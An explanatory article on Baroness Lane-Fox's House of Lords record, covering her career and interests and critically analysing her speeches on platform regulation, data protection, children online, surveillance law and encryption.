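# Martha Lane Fox in the House of Lords: technology regulation, online safety and artificial intelligence

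## Who is Martha Lane Fox in the House of Lords, and what does her record contain?

Martha Lane Fox is a British technology entrepreneur who has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, since March 2013. Her title is Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho, with a hyphen that her own name lacks. She is a crossbencher, a member who sits and votes independently of any party. Technology has been her main subject since her first speech, though she also speaks on disability, health, climate and business.

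Walker (2013), in *Martha becomes Baroness Lane-Fox*, reported that the House of Lords Appointments Commission had recommended Martha Lane Fox as one of two new non-party peers. She took her seat on 26 March 2013, according to Hansard (2013), the official, lightly edited report of what members say in Parliament. She gave her maiden speech on 13 May, in the debate on the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for the coming session. Parallel Parliament, a website that reprints Hansard member by member, includes the text in *Queen's Speech Debate* (2013).

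### Career and public roles

Lane Fox and Brent Hoberman started lastminute.com, an online travel and leisure business, in 1998, and the company survived the dotcom crash of 2000. In 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, asked her to help get more people online as the country's digital inclusion champion. She kept the post after the government changed in 2010, but her title no longer contained the word "inclusion", as she recalled in a debate in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Exclusion* (2024).

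The new government also asked her to review Directgov, then its main website for the public. She sent her report, *Directgov 2010 and Beyond*, to the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude in late 2010. She wanted Directgov to become the front end for every department's online transactions, and outside developers to be able to build on the same services. A new team in the Cabinet Office would control how people experienced government online, instead of each department publishing as it pleased. A chief executive for digital would have authority over that experience and could direct what departments spent on it. The review led to the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central team that builds and sets standards for online public services. Its best-known product is GOV.UK, the single site that replaced Directgov in 2012.

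Alongside this work she founded Go On UK, a charity that spread basic digital skills, and then Doteveryone, which focused on how companies and public bodies use technology. Doteveryone's *Highlights from the House of Lords digital understanding debate* names her as founder and executive chair in September 2017. Parallel Parliament's *Retail Sector* (2021) includes a July 2019 speech in which she, still its chair, described Doteveryone to the House as championing responsible technology.

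Her corporate posts matter more for understanding her speeches. She joined the board of Twitter in 2016 and left in October 2022, when Elon Musk bought the company and removed its directors. She is also chancellor, the ceremonial head, of the Open University, which teaches mainly at a distance. She declared that post in September 2017 and still held it in January 2026, according to her speech in Parallel Parliament's *Schools and Universities* (2026). In June 2023 she introduced herself as the new president of the British Chambers of Commerce, a national network of local business groups, and declared the same role in November 2025. By June 2025 she was also on the board of Multiverse, which trains apprentices and employees, as she mentioned in a speech in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies* (2025).

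Lane Fox resumed official work for the state under the Labour government elected in 2024. The government set out to create a "digital centre of government", a reorganised central team for online public services, and appointed a panel of outsiders to help design it. The government calls her the panel's co-chair. She called herself its chair in a December 2024 speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, and the minister replying also spoke of her "chairing the board". Six weeks later, she was described as "an adviser" in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho debates involving the Cabinet Office* (2025). Whatever its title, the role was advisory and did not make her a minister.

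On 28 April 2026 Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, also named her chair of his London AI and Jobs Taskforce (Mayor of London, *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox as Chair of new London AI*, 2026). Its members include trade unionists, the head of a research institute and the finance chief of the City of London Corporation. Khan asked them to examine how AI is changing work in London and to recommend practical steps on skills and routes into jobs.

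### What a crossbencher can and cannot do

As a crossbencher, Lane Fox has the same formal powers as any other backbench member of the Lords. She can speak, question ministers, propose amendments to bills, vote and sit on committees, but she cannot bind the government. If the Lords vote to change a government bill, the elected House of Commons can reverse the change. After a debate on a general subject, ministers have to reply but don't have to act.

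A minister's reply by letter can still be useful because it puts the government's position in writing, where other members can use it. After Lane Fox's debate on the World Wide Web in January 2014, the minister, Lord Bates, agreed to answer her remaining points by letter, and the government published his answer online, as described in *House of Lords debate the 25th anniversary of the Web* (2014). In June 2025 another minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, sent her a two-page letter on public procurement eleven days after a debate on AI.

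Her contributions fall under several kinds of proceeding:

- **Oral question.** A member puts a short question to a minister in the chamber, and others follow up. Lane Fox usually appears in the record as one of those others. She gets one brief intervention and one answer.
- **General debate.** Members air a subject without deciding anything, often on a motion that the House "takes note" of it. UK Parliament's *Lords debates digital understanding in the UK* (2017) explains that these debates normally fall on a Thursday and let members draw on their own experience. Thirty-four members spoke in the one she opened that September.
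- **Committee report debate.** A select committee takes evidence and publishes recommendations. The House later discusses the report and a minister responds.
- **Bill stages.** At second reading members discuss the principle of a bill; at committee stage they go through proposed amendments. A private member's bill comes from someone who is not a minister, and few become law without government support.
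- **Grand Committee.** Some debates and bill stages take place in a room away from the main chamber, where members do not hold votes.

How much Lane Fox can say depends heavily on the format. On 6 March 2025 she used 75 words in a question about phones in schools and 1,003 in a speech for International Women's Day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho Alert Sample*. Her speeches contain her reasoning, while a question can show what was on her mind that week.

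She has also served on committees. UK Parliament's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho* lists her as chair of the Lords COVID-19 Committee, which studied the pandemic's long-term effects, from 11 June 2020 to 28 April 2022. She sat on the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which draws members from both Houses, from 6 November 2017 to 19 January 2022, though she was already introducing herself as a new member in July 2017.

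### Technology contributions, 2013 to 2026

The entries below come from Hansard, mostly through Parallel Parliament's reprints. They leave out speeches with little or no bearing on technology. A few short questions from 2018–19, 2021–22 or after July 2026 may also be missing.

| Date | Proceeding | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2013 | Queen's Speech debate (maiden speech) | Digital skills and internet access |
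| 19 June 2013 | Oral question | Children and adult material online |
| 17 October 2013 | Debate | Technology in drugs policy |
| 16 January 2014 | Take-note debate, on her motion | 25 years of the World Wide Web |
| 25 February 2014 | Oral question | Technology jobs and careers guidance |
| 16 July 2014 | Bill, second reading | Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill |
| 20 November 2014 | Debate | Children's rights and digital technology |
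| 26 January 2015 | Bill, committee stage | Communications data in the Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill |
| 14 July 2016 | Debate | Poverty and internet use |
| 11 January 2017 | Oral question | Coding in schools |
| 28 June 2017 | Oral question | Extremist propaganda online |
| 10 July 2017 | Oral question | Ethics teaching in computer science |
| 10 July 2017 | Debate | National security, platforms and encryption |
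| 7 September 2017 | Take-note debate, on her motion | Digital understanding |
| 10 October 2017 | Bill, second reading | Data Protection Bill |
| 15 November 2017 | Oral question | Policy-making and the pace of technology |
| 11 January 2018 | Debate | News on social media |
| 2 April 2019 | Debate, Grand Committee | Climate investment and disinformation |
| 18 July 2019 | Debate | Trade unions and platform work |
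| 8 January 2020 | Oral question | Cyber defence |
| 6 February 2020 | Debate | The Cairncross Review of journalism |
| 6 February 2020 | Debate | Climate technology and misinformation |
| 4 June 2020 | Oral question | Delay to online harms legislation |
| 15 June 2020 | Oral question | Children without internet at home |
| 24 June 2020 | Oral question | National data strategy |
| 9 December 2020 | Oral question | Young people, broadcasting and news |
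| 30 June 2023 | Committee report debate | Digital fraud |
| 6 September 2023 | Committee report debate, Grand Committee, on her motion | *Beyond Digital*, on life after Covid |
| 8 February 2024 | Committee report debate | Digital exclusion |
| 22 February 2024 | Debate | Poverty and digital access |
| 17 October 2024 | Debate | Technology in the UN development goals |
| 13 December 2024 | Private member's bill, second reading | Automated decisions by public bodies |
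| 16 January 2025 | Debate | Technology billionaires and international order |
| 23 January 2025 | Debate | Government procurement and growth |
| 6 March 2025 | Oral question | Mobile phones in schools |
| 6 March 2025 | Debate | Women in technology |
| 13 June 2025 | Committee report debate | Growing AI and creative technology companies |
| 8 January 2026 | Debate | Language learning and AI |
| 13 July 2026 | Oral question | AI and employment |

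Only four of these thirty-nine contributions concern a bill, and she does not move an amendment of her own in any of them. Thirteen are questions. The other twenty-two are from debates where the House was not considering legislation, so most of the record is an attempt to persuade ministers and fellow members, and her votes or drafting would be a poor guide to it.

Two things partly explain the long gap from December 2020 to June 2023. For roughly the first sixteen months she was still chairing the COVID-19 Committee, whose digital work she discussed in UK Parliament's *House of Lords Podcast* (2021). She then fell seriously ill. On her return she told the House that she had been absent for many months, partly because of "severe hospitalisation", in a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Fighting Fraud* (2023). The House did not debate her committee's *Beyond Digital* report until that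 September, nearly two years after the committee finished its work, and she took the blame for the delay.

A search by debate title would miss much of what she has said about technology. For instance, her warning about technology billionaires is in Parallel Parliament's *Rules-based International Order* (2025). She also speaks on other subjects. The table includes only seven of the fourteen debates and question sessions that Parallel Parliament lists for her between November 2024 and early April 2026. The rest range from energy storage to wheelchair services.

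Westminster Brief's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho* sometimes lists other members' words under her name. The speech in its entry for 13 June 2025 pays tribute to "my friend, the noble Baroness, Lady Lane-Fox", so it was evidently given by someone else. In the entry for 11 December 2025, she appears to speak as a Conservative, but Parallel Parliament's *Wheelchair and Community Equipment Strategy* (2025) gives her speech a quite different opening. The July 2026 entry appears to be hers, because the speaker declares that she chairs the Mayor's taskforce.

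### Declared interests

Members of the Lords must disclose a job, shareholding or other role when it bears on a debate, but they can still take part. The House values members with direct experience of an industry, and requires disclosure so that listeners know what financial interests or loyalties a speaker might have.

Lane Fox's position as a Twitter director was awkward because she spoke repeatedly about social media in the House of Lords. She did not hide the conflict. In January 2018, after another peer had confessed to hypocrisy, she told the House that she must be "Judas", and in February 2020 she described herself as "entirely conflicted". Both remarks are in Parallel Parliament's *Public Service Broadcasting Online* (2020). She was less explicit when she asked about extremist propaganda in June 2017 and about harm to children online in June 2020. On those occasions she referred only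 to her interests in the register, the public list that members keep up to date. Someone reading only those exchanges would not learn that she was a Twitter director.

Her Twitter directorship gave her knowledge that few other members had, but also a stake in the outcome. That stake probably matters most where her argument suited the company, as when she objected in July 2017 to blaming social media for radicalisation. It matters less where she raised something Twitter might have preferred to avoid, such as the working conditions of content moderators. She brought these up in July 2019 and listed Twitter first among her examples.

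Her work with government also matters when reading her speeches. She has defended GDS in the House, having helped to create it. But she has also criticised ministers while advising them. In December 2024, just after declaring her role on the digital panel, she called what she had seen of the government's AI plans "a horror show".

Her interests overlap most in procurement. In January 2025 she urged ministers to change how the state buys technology while she was advising on its digital plans. That June she pressed for more government contracts to go to growing British companies, citing her experience on the board of Multiverse, which had dealt with government contracts. She may well be right that the system is slow and favours large suppliers, but a company she helps to direct could gain if ministers agreed.

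## How does she want technology companies held to account, and what has she said about online safety?

Lane Fox thinks the largest technology companies have too much power, and she has urged ministers to press them harder, but she has been less specific about how. Her most concrete proposals came in a debate on data protection, where she wanted consumer groups to be able to bring complaints on their own initiative and the regulator to have more secure funding. On social media, she mostly warned against responses she thought would fail. She has no recorded speech or vote on the Online Safety Bill, the main UK law on the subject.

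### Platforms and terrorism

The House held a general debate on security on 10 July 2017, after terrorist attacks that spring on Westminster, Manchester and London Bridge. Baroness Vere of Norbiton, a government whip, proposed the debate, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates UK security* (2017). Ministers wanted social media companies to remove extremist material faster. Lane Fox, then a Twitter director, thought much of the criticism was misdirected.

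She did not defend the industry as a whole. In the speech, which Parallel Parliament reprints, she said five companies had "unimaginable power" over life online, naming Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. She did not include Twitter, a much smaller company. She had expected the web to spread power and let many more people be heard, and she said she had seldom been more surprised in her life than when it did not.

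But she called it "politically convenient and intellectually lazy" to blame social media for terrorism, since few people become radicalised entirely online. She cited the researchers Peter Neumann and Shiraz Maher, who had written that the big platforms had already cracked down on jihadist accounts and that most jihadists had moved to encrypted messaging services such as Telegram. She thought this had changed the problem without solving it. She also borrowed an example from a lecture by John Kerry, the former US secretary of state. Protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square had organised on Twitter during the Arab spring, and she said they had needed its anonymity to stay safe.

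The point about Telegram is weaker than it sounds, because a recruiter who has to leave a public platform for a private messaging service loses the chance to reach people who weren't looking for him. Forcing recruiters off public platforms may therefore help, even if it doesn't stop committed extremists from talking to each other.

Lane Fox put some faith in a voluntary scheme, a joint forum to counter terrorism that Twitter, Facebook, Microsoft and YouTube had just announced. She told the House that the forum would develop software to detect terrorist material, bring academics and governments into research, help smaller companies set up their own systems, and support people who argue against extremists online. She didn't say what should happen if the companies failed to do these things.

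Lord King had raised Germany's new law, which threatened social networks with large fines if they did not remove illegal content. Lane Fox thought such fines "might be the wrong solution and hard to implement". In the same passage she said the companies had been too slow to recognise how serious the content on their services was, and that governments must hold their "feet to the fire". She did not offer an alternative to fines, and it is hard to see how governments could do this without some kind of penalty.

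She worried that politicians would damage the open internet by acting too hastily. Twelve days earlier she had asked the Home Office minister, Baroness Williams of Trafford, whether protecting an open and free internet was as essential as removing terrorist videos. Williams agreed that free speech online was important, but said there was a fine balance between free speech and extremist speech, and defended the policy of removing extremist material.

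### The 90% filter

Lane Fox used an example to show the House why automatic removal is difficult. If Twitter ran an algorithm that was 90% accurate at finding inappropriate content, she said, it might wrongly remove 50 million tweets. She gave no total, but if those are the 10% that the algorithm gets wrong, the total is 500 million, about the number people were posting each day.

The arithmetic works only on one reading of "90% accuracy". Suppose that one million of the 500 million tweets really are inappropriate:

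| What "90% accurate" means | Tweets wrongly removed |
|---|---|
| Nine in ten of all the filter's decisions are right | 49 to 50 million |
| The filter finds nine in ten of the inappropriate tweets | Impossible to tell |
| Nine in ten of the tweets it removes are inappropriate | 100,000, if it finds 900,000 inappropriate ones |

On the first reading, the filter makes 50 million mistakes. At most one million of these are inappropriate tweets that it missed, so at least 49 million are harmless tweets that it removed. The second reading is closest to her words, but it covers only the inappropriate tweets, not the other 499 million. On the third, the filter removes a million tweets, a tenth of them wrongly.

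Even the first reading depends on how common inappropriate tweets are. If a tenth of all tweets were inappropriate, a filter that removed nothing would be right 90% of the time and would wrongly remove no tweets. To calculate the number of wrongful removals, one needs to know how many tweets are harmless and what share of those the filter flags.

Her underlying point is sound, though. When harmful posts are rare and the total is enormous, even a low error rate affects many innocent people. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless tweet in a thousand would catch about half a million of them. A company can reduce the damage by having staff check what the filter flags, or by setting it to act only on clear cases, though it will then miss more harmful posts. Her example is therefore a good argument against careless automatic deletion, but much weaker evidence that a legal duty to deal with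 harmful content would be unworkable.

### Trust, and differences between companies

Lane Fox spoke about social media again on 11 January 2018, in a debate proposed by Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online. The debate was about the role of platforms as publishers of news, as UK Parliament's *Lords debates online news and content publishers* (2018) explains. Lane Fox began with research by her charity Doteveryone, which had found that 63% of UK adults did not trust technology, and that only one in five people thought technology companies were doing something valuable with their data. More than 90% wanted to know what happened to their data, but only 30% could find out.

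The last pair of figures is the most useful, because "trust in technology" could mean almost anything. The gap between wanting to know and being able to find out suggests that companies should have to explain themselves better. In the speech, Lane Fox called the loss of trust "corrosive" but did not draw that conclusion, and she moved on to what she had learned on Twitter's board. Doteveryone's chief executive, Rachel Coldicutt, was more direct about the law. She told a parliamentary committee that the charity was "pretty unambiguously in favour of regulation", in evidence published by UK Parliament.

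Lane Fox mainly asked the House to be specific. She said that Twitter, Facebook, Amazon and Google were different businesses and that good policy had to treat them differently. Twitter had 350 million users but fewer than 3,000 staff and had never made a profit, while Google had $70 billion on its balance sheet. She added that the $106 billion fortune of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, could pay off the UK's national debt twice. This was wrong, as it would have covered only about a twentieth of the debt. She may have been thinking of the government's borrowing for one year.

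This argument suited Twitter, because a rule designed for Google could ruin a company with far less money. It is also a reasonable principle of regulation. But a small service can do serious harm, so a company's size and profits shouldn't alone determine its duties. Parliament had to deal with this problem in the Online Safety Bill five years later.

She also argued that companies would not deal with abuse properly until more women held senior jobs. She had been only the second woman to join Twitter's board, while Facebook had two women directors and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had one. She wanted more women in engineering as well as in boardrooms, because she saw unpleasant behaviour online as partly an engineering problem. She seems to have reasoned that people who are abused more often are more likely to notice how a product enables abuse. That's plausible, but she cited no evidence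 that companies with more women in these roles had less abuse on their services.

Finally, she warned that Russia, China and North Korea understood the internet better than most countries. She said China had built a parallel internet and was compiling profiles of its citizens to reward good behaviour. She called the UK "a minnow" by comparison, and said the European technology sector was only 7% of the size of the American one. She wanted peers to keep these larger threats in mind while discussing domestic policy.

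In February 2020, when the House debated the Cairncross Review, a government-commissioned study of the future of journalism, she was similarly wary of looking only at restrictions. She thought the review defended old kinds of journalism without enough imagination about new ones. She said the £10 million promised for innovation was "10 times too little", and spent most of her speech praising media start-ups and experiments at newspapers.

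### Data rights that people cannot use

Lane Fox was far more precise about the Data Protection Bill, which had its second reading on 10 October 2017. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect the following May, gave people rights over the information organisations held about them. The Bill would fit the GDPR into UK law and settle the choices it left to each country.

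She welcomed the Bill's aims but said she had found it "incredibly hard to read and even harder to understand". She argued that if an internet entrepreneur could not follow the text, ordinary people had little chance. The GDPR alone had 99 articles and 173 recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. She also read out a provision of the Bill that defined "the applied Chapter 2" as "Chapter 2 of this Part as applied by this Chapter".

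In the text that Parallel Parliament reprints, she argued that a right has value only if people know they have it, and that they also need to know what it means, how to use it, what a breach looks like and how to get redress. She tested some of the new rights against this standard. The right to portability lets people take their data from one service to another, but she asked where an ordinary person would keep it. In one newspaper story, a journalist had asked Facebook for eight years of data and received 800 printed pages. The right to erase a social media history was difficult for a different reason, because other people might have posted the material. As algorithms grew more complex, it might also become hard to separate one person's data from everyone else's.

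She also worried about small companies. An industry source had told her that nobody they had spoken to at a recent start-up event could confidently say they had a plan for the GDPR. She understood clause 13 to give companies 21 days to show bias from algorithms. She asked what this would mean for a small AI company building a transport or health app, and wanted the government to offer such firms education and practical help.

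#### Complaints without a named victim

Her most specific objection was that the Bill left out an optional power in article 80(2) of the GDPR. Article 80(1) lets a person ask a non-profit group to bring a complaint for them. Under article 80(2), a country can allow such groups to act without being asked. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, explained in a briefing that qualifying groups could then use the powers in articles 77 to 79 by themselves. They could complain to the regulator, take the regulator to court if it failed to do its job, or sue the organisation that had misused the data.

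Lane Fox thought the power was necessary because people often don't know who holds their data. Someone who doesn't know about a breach can't instruct a group to complain about it. She pointed out that Citizens Advice and the consumer organisation Which? could already take action of their own under other consumer laws, and saw no good reason to treat data differently.

Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Bill 2017* lists Labour and Liberal Democrat frontbenchers and Baroness Kidron among the power's other supporters, and names only one peer who opposed it, the Conservative Baroness Neville-Rolfe. Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour, said the power would help protect victims' anonymity and that the Information Commissioner supported it.

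Baroness Williams, replying for the government to two other peers who had raised article 80, said that groups could act where individuals had "mandated them to do so", and that this was an important new right (Parallel Parliament, *2nd reading*, 2017). She described article 80(1), which nobody had complained about, but did not address the main point, because she gave no reason for leaving out article 80(2).

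The campaign group Privacy International (2018) noted that the Bill still lacked the power when it reached report stage in the Lords that December. The final Act, passed in May 2018, required ministers to review the question later. Their review, published in February 2021, rejected the power Lane Fox had proposed. They found too little evidence that the existing system was failing, and were not convinced that the benefits would outweigh the costs to businesses, the regulator and the courts.

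#### Paying the regulator

If individuals can't enforce their rights and groups aren't allowed to act for them, most enforcement is left to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Lane Fox did not think it could cope. It had to investigate breaches, educate the public, advise businesses and work with regulators abroad. In March 2017 the commissioner had asked Parliament about recruiting 200 more staff, but the ICO paid much less than private companies for the same skills.

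The ICO funded its data protection work with fees from organisations that handle personal data, so its income depended on how many organisations paid rather than on the number and complexity of the problems it had to deal with. Lane Fox suggested "statutory funding" as an alternative but did not give an amount or explain how it would work.

Williams said that the government was committed to giving the commissioner adequate resources, but would keep the system of charges and was consulting on new ones. She was also unwilling to change the Bill's language, which she said was complex because it covered every kind of personal data. She said most organisations would need to understand only one part of it, and the ICO would publish guidance for everyone else.

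### Children, education and the age of 13

The Bill also set the age at which children could consent to an online service using their data. The government had chosen 13, the lowest age the GDPR allowed. Several peers wanted a higher age or more consultation, and Lane Fox acknowledged a poll in which about 80% of the public supported raising the age.

She disagreed, mainly because children were ignoring the existing limits. Citing the Children's Society, she said that 80% of children under 13 had lied about their age to open a social media account. Two other peers said the society's survey had found that almost three-quarters of young people had an account before they turned 13, which also supports her point. She had watched her own godchildren set up fake accounts. She argued that it was wrong to put policing at the centre of children's relationship with the internet, and that it was better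 to help parents and teachers than to use "the long arm of the law".

Lord Storey, a former primary head teacher, said this did not quite match his experience. He had dealt with badly bullied children and found that the bullying came from social media, and he wondered how children as young as eight had managed to join Facebook. He suspected that the answer was a mixture of enforcement, parental education and teaching children their rights. Earl Listowel said Lane Fox had somewhat reassured him, but he remained concerned. In her reply, Williams kept the age at 13 and cited Lane Fox's point that online communities can be an educational and social resource for young people.

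Lane Fox's objection to policing children did not extend to stricter rules on companies, and by June 2020 she was asking for them. During the first pandemic lockdown she told Williams that harm to children online had increased while the government had delayed its online harms bill. Ministers had also set no date for a code of conduct that Kidron had campaigned for, which would require online services to design their products to protect children's data. Lane Fox asked when the government would fill the gaps. "The delays are regrettable," Williams replied, promising the bill as soon as possible but giving no date. The bill took much longer than the code, which took effect that September and gave companies a further year to comply.

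### The Online Safety Bill

The bill that Lane Fox had asked about became the Online Safety Bill. It reached the Lords on 18 January 2023, more than two and a half years after her question, and became law on 26 October, according to UK Parliament's list of versions of the bill. The minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, explained how it would work in the debate published by Parallel Parliament as *Second Reading*. Services would have to assess the risk of illegal content and of harm to children, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. The regulator, Ofcom, could demand information and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. In serious cases it could ask a court to block a service.

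Lane Fox did not speak on the Bill at any stage, according to Parallel Parliament's record of her contributions. The site lists speeches on the Bill by other crossbenchers, as in *23 Baroness Finlay of Llandaff debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture*, so an indexing error is unlikely to explain the absence of speeches by her. She was also not among the six peers Parkinson named as members of the joint committee that had examined the draft.

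She did not vote on it either. The House divided four times, all at report stage, according to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament* (2023):

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Make services consider features and designs that harm children, as well as harmful content | Agreed, 240 to 168 |
| 12 July 2023 | Review whether criminal offences cover animal torture content online | Agreed, 211 to 171 |
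| 19 July 2023 | Let a platform's size or its functions, instead of both together, decide its category of duties | Agreed, 196 to 183 |
| 19 July 2023 | Let services ask the Information Commissioner to review certain Ofcom notices | Rejected, 70 to 178 |

Lane Fox is in none of the official lists of members who voted, each published as UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023). Two of the votes concerned questions she had raised. The first was on Kidron's amendment on product design, which crossbenchers supported by 50 votes to two. The second was on an amendment on categories, which would let Ofcom put a small but risky platform under stricter duties, one way of treating companies differently.

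Her illness explains much of her absence, since the second reading was on 1 February and the committee stage ended on 22 June. But she was back on 30 June for at least one debate, six days before report stage began. It was not unusual for her to miss the votes that followed, since the most recent vote Parallel Parliament listed for her as of April 2026 was from April 2021. Her absence is therefore poor evidence of what she thought of the Bill, including whether she still had doubts about large fines.

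She has said little in the House about online safety since then, and there is no known contribution from her on how Ofcom enforces the Act. Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2025) records a brief intervention on mobile phones in schools in March 2025. Westminster Brief lists ten sessions under her name from May 2025 to July 2026, and none has a title about online safety.

In 2017 she was worried about the power of five technology companies, but her concern has since shifted to individual owners. In a debate on the international order in January 2025, she warned of "unregulated technologies and the unchecked influence of technology billionaires". She gave Elon Musk, by then Twitter's owner, as her example of the danger of concentrated power.

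Policy on children has also changed. In exchanges reprinted by the parliamentary website TheyWorkForYou, a peer thanked ministers for a binding commitment to restrict social media for under-16s, either by age or by limiting features such as addictive design. Lane Fox's 2017 argument counts against an age limit that children can evade by giving a false date of birth, but much less against limits on features, because those put the burden on the company.

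## Does she think Parliament, Whitehall and the public understand technology well enough to govern it?

For the most part, Lane Fox thinks they do not. Since 2014 she has told the House that its members make decisions about technology they don't understand, and she has often included herself. She has said much the same about ministers and civil servants, and in 2017 she extended the argument to the public. She has been clearer about the problem than about how to solve it, and the Government Digital Service (GDS), the success she cited most proudly, has a more mixed record than she suggested.

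### A surveillance law passed in a week

She first made the argument at length on 16 July 2014, at the second reading of the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill. The Bill concerned communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Phone and internet companies had been keeping this data for up to a year under rules based on an EU directive. The European Court of Justice struck down the directive in April 2014, and the government waited until July to bring in a replacement. The Commons then passed it in a single day.

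Ministers said the Bill only preserved existing powers. They argued that without it, companies might delete records that the police used in most serious criminal cases. Clause 4 stated that warrants and requests for data also applied to companies based abroad, which ministers said had always been the intention.

Lane Fox's first complaint was about speed. In the speech, which Parallel Parliament reprints, she said she considered herself fairly digitally literate but had struggled to follow the Bill. She said that even the meaning of "metadata" was complicated, and that such data could quickly identify an individual. She expected technology to be at the core of all legislation soon, and suggested that the House review its members' skills.

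The law was due to lapse after two and a half years, and the Commons had added reviews every six months. Because members had so little time, she backed a call from Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, for it to lapse after six months instead.

Her last objection was to the scale of data collection. She accepted that the security services should be able to track a suspect, but did not see why the state should collect all data just because it could. The police need reasonable suspicion and a warrant to search a home, and she wanted the same protection online. She said an expert panel appointed by President Obama had found only one case, about money laundering, in which bulk collection of phone records had helped.

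The comparison with a search warrant is a good argument about who should be allowed to see the data, but it doesn't settle whether companies should keep it. Once the police have a suspect, they often want to know who that person was in touch with months earlier, and they can find out only if a company kept the person's records before they were under suspicion. The American evidence also only partly applies to Britain, because it came from an intelligence agency's own store of phone records. In Britain, companies held the data and the police used it for ordinary crime as well as terrorism.

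The courts later shared many of her doubts. The MPs David Davis and Tom Watson challenged the Act, and in July 2015 the High Court ruled that its main section on data retention was incompatible with EU law. The government appealed. In December 2016 the European court ruled that countries could not make companies keep everyone's data to fight crime, though they could order targeted retention in serious cases. In January 2018 the Court of Appeal held that the Act had been unlawful because it let officials obtain data for purposes other than fighting serious crime, and without approval from a court or another independent body.

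By then the Act had expired, and Parliament had replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 after several reviews and much longer scrutiny. The new law gave judges a part in approving the most intrusive warrants, but kept data retention and extended it to records of which internet services people connect to.

### The attempt to add more powers in 2015

On 26 January 2015, less than three weeks after the terrorist attacks in Paris, Lords King, Blair, West and Carlile tried to add new communications-data powers to the Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill. They took most of the text from a 2012 draft bill that critics called the "snoopers' charter". They argued that the police were losing access to data because people were moving from phone calls to internet services, and that waiting until after the general election that May was too dangerous.

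Lane Fox opposed them, though she said all four were friends. She wanted Parliament to wait for the reviews already under way, including one by a panel she sat on at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. She also wanted ministers to talk more to the technology industry and civil liberties groups.

Her other argument was about trust. She disagreed with Lord West's view that the public had little interest in the subject, citing a YouGov survey in which only 6% of people thought the government had a coherent data strategy, and another poll in which 2% trusted it with their data. People who don't trust the state can move to services it can't easily monitor. Her examples were Wickr, an app whose messages disappear, and Facebook's new site on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' locations. If enough people did this, a law meant to increase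 data collection could reduce it. The polls don't show that they would, though, and someone who distrusts the government with data may still want the police to have it.

Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat, challenged the claim about lost access. The government had put the gap at 25% of the data, rising to 35%, but the parliamentary committee that examined the 2012 draft had called the figure "unhelpful and potentially misleading". The committee also found that part of the problem was that the police could not use the data they already had. Ludford counted five reviews in progress and objected that the amendments left out safeguards the committee had wanted. Lord King withdrew the amendments, brought them back a week later and withdrew them again.

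Lane Fox's positions in 2014 and 2015 are hard to reconcile. If the 2014 Act had lapsed after six months, as she wanted, it would have ended in January 2015, before any of the major reviews had reported. Parliament would have had to rush through another law or do without one. The longer deadline gave Parliament time for the careful debate she was asking for.

Her own panel reported in July 2015 that the existing law was unclear and called for a new one with more involvement from judges. But it said the intelligence agencies should still be able to collect and analyse intercepted material in bulk, with stronger safeguards. That position was more accommodating than the one she had taken in the House a year earlier.

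### Encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Lane Fox has defended it consistently. In 2014 she said that allegations of British and American agencies undermining encryption would alarm anyone who trusted the web with their medical or financial records. In her July 2017 security speech, she praised Robert Hannigan, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, for explaining why a "back door" into encryption was a flawed idea. That September she criticised politicians who wanted to scrap the system that keeps people's information safe.

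Her main reason is that a company can't build a weakness that only honest officials will use. Criminals and hostile states can look for it too, so it puts every user at risk, most of whom nobody suspects. But she did not say what the police should do when they have a warrant and still can't read a suspect's messages. A common answer is that they can use communications data, since encryption often hides what people say but not whom they contact. That makes the records she worried about in 2014 more valuable to investigators.

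### From digital skills to digital understanding

Lane Fox's earlier work was mainly about getting people online. In July 2013 she asked the government how it would help adults learn to use digital services. Lord Wallace of Saltaire said a new cross-government team would coordinate the work, and officials were designing help for people who could not use online services alone. She replied that the poorest households had the most to gain but were often the hardest to reach. Wallace described a Bradford housing association that ran centres where tenants could get help, and a government scheme with social landlords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Strategy* (2013).

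By 7 September 2017, when she opened a debate on digital understanding, she thought digital skills were no longer enough. She said about 91% of people in the UK could use the internet. Nearly all users could work a search engine, but only half could tell the results from the adverts. Around two-thirds of people with digital skills could shop and bank online, but a third of those made no checks before entering personal or financial details.

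She defined a skill as something a person can learn and complete, such as downloading an app or making a payment, and understanding as a lifelong process of learning what technology does and how it affects people. She gave the example that companies might use the data people leave behind online to show a well-off person adverts for a holiday home, but a poor person a high-interest loan or a bad insurance deal. Both could have the skills to use the website without understanding why they were seeing different things.

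The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that education is the best remedy. If half of users can't recognise an advert, the search company may have labelled it badly, and a rule on labelling would help everyone. Lane Fox, who was still a Twitter director, put much of the responsibility on the public. She said it was tempting to blame the technology giants and political strategists, but they had created only "some of the hollow vessels". "We are the users", she said. Her proposal a month later to let consumer groups bring data complaints was a better answer, because it didn't depend on how much each person understood.

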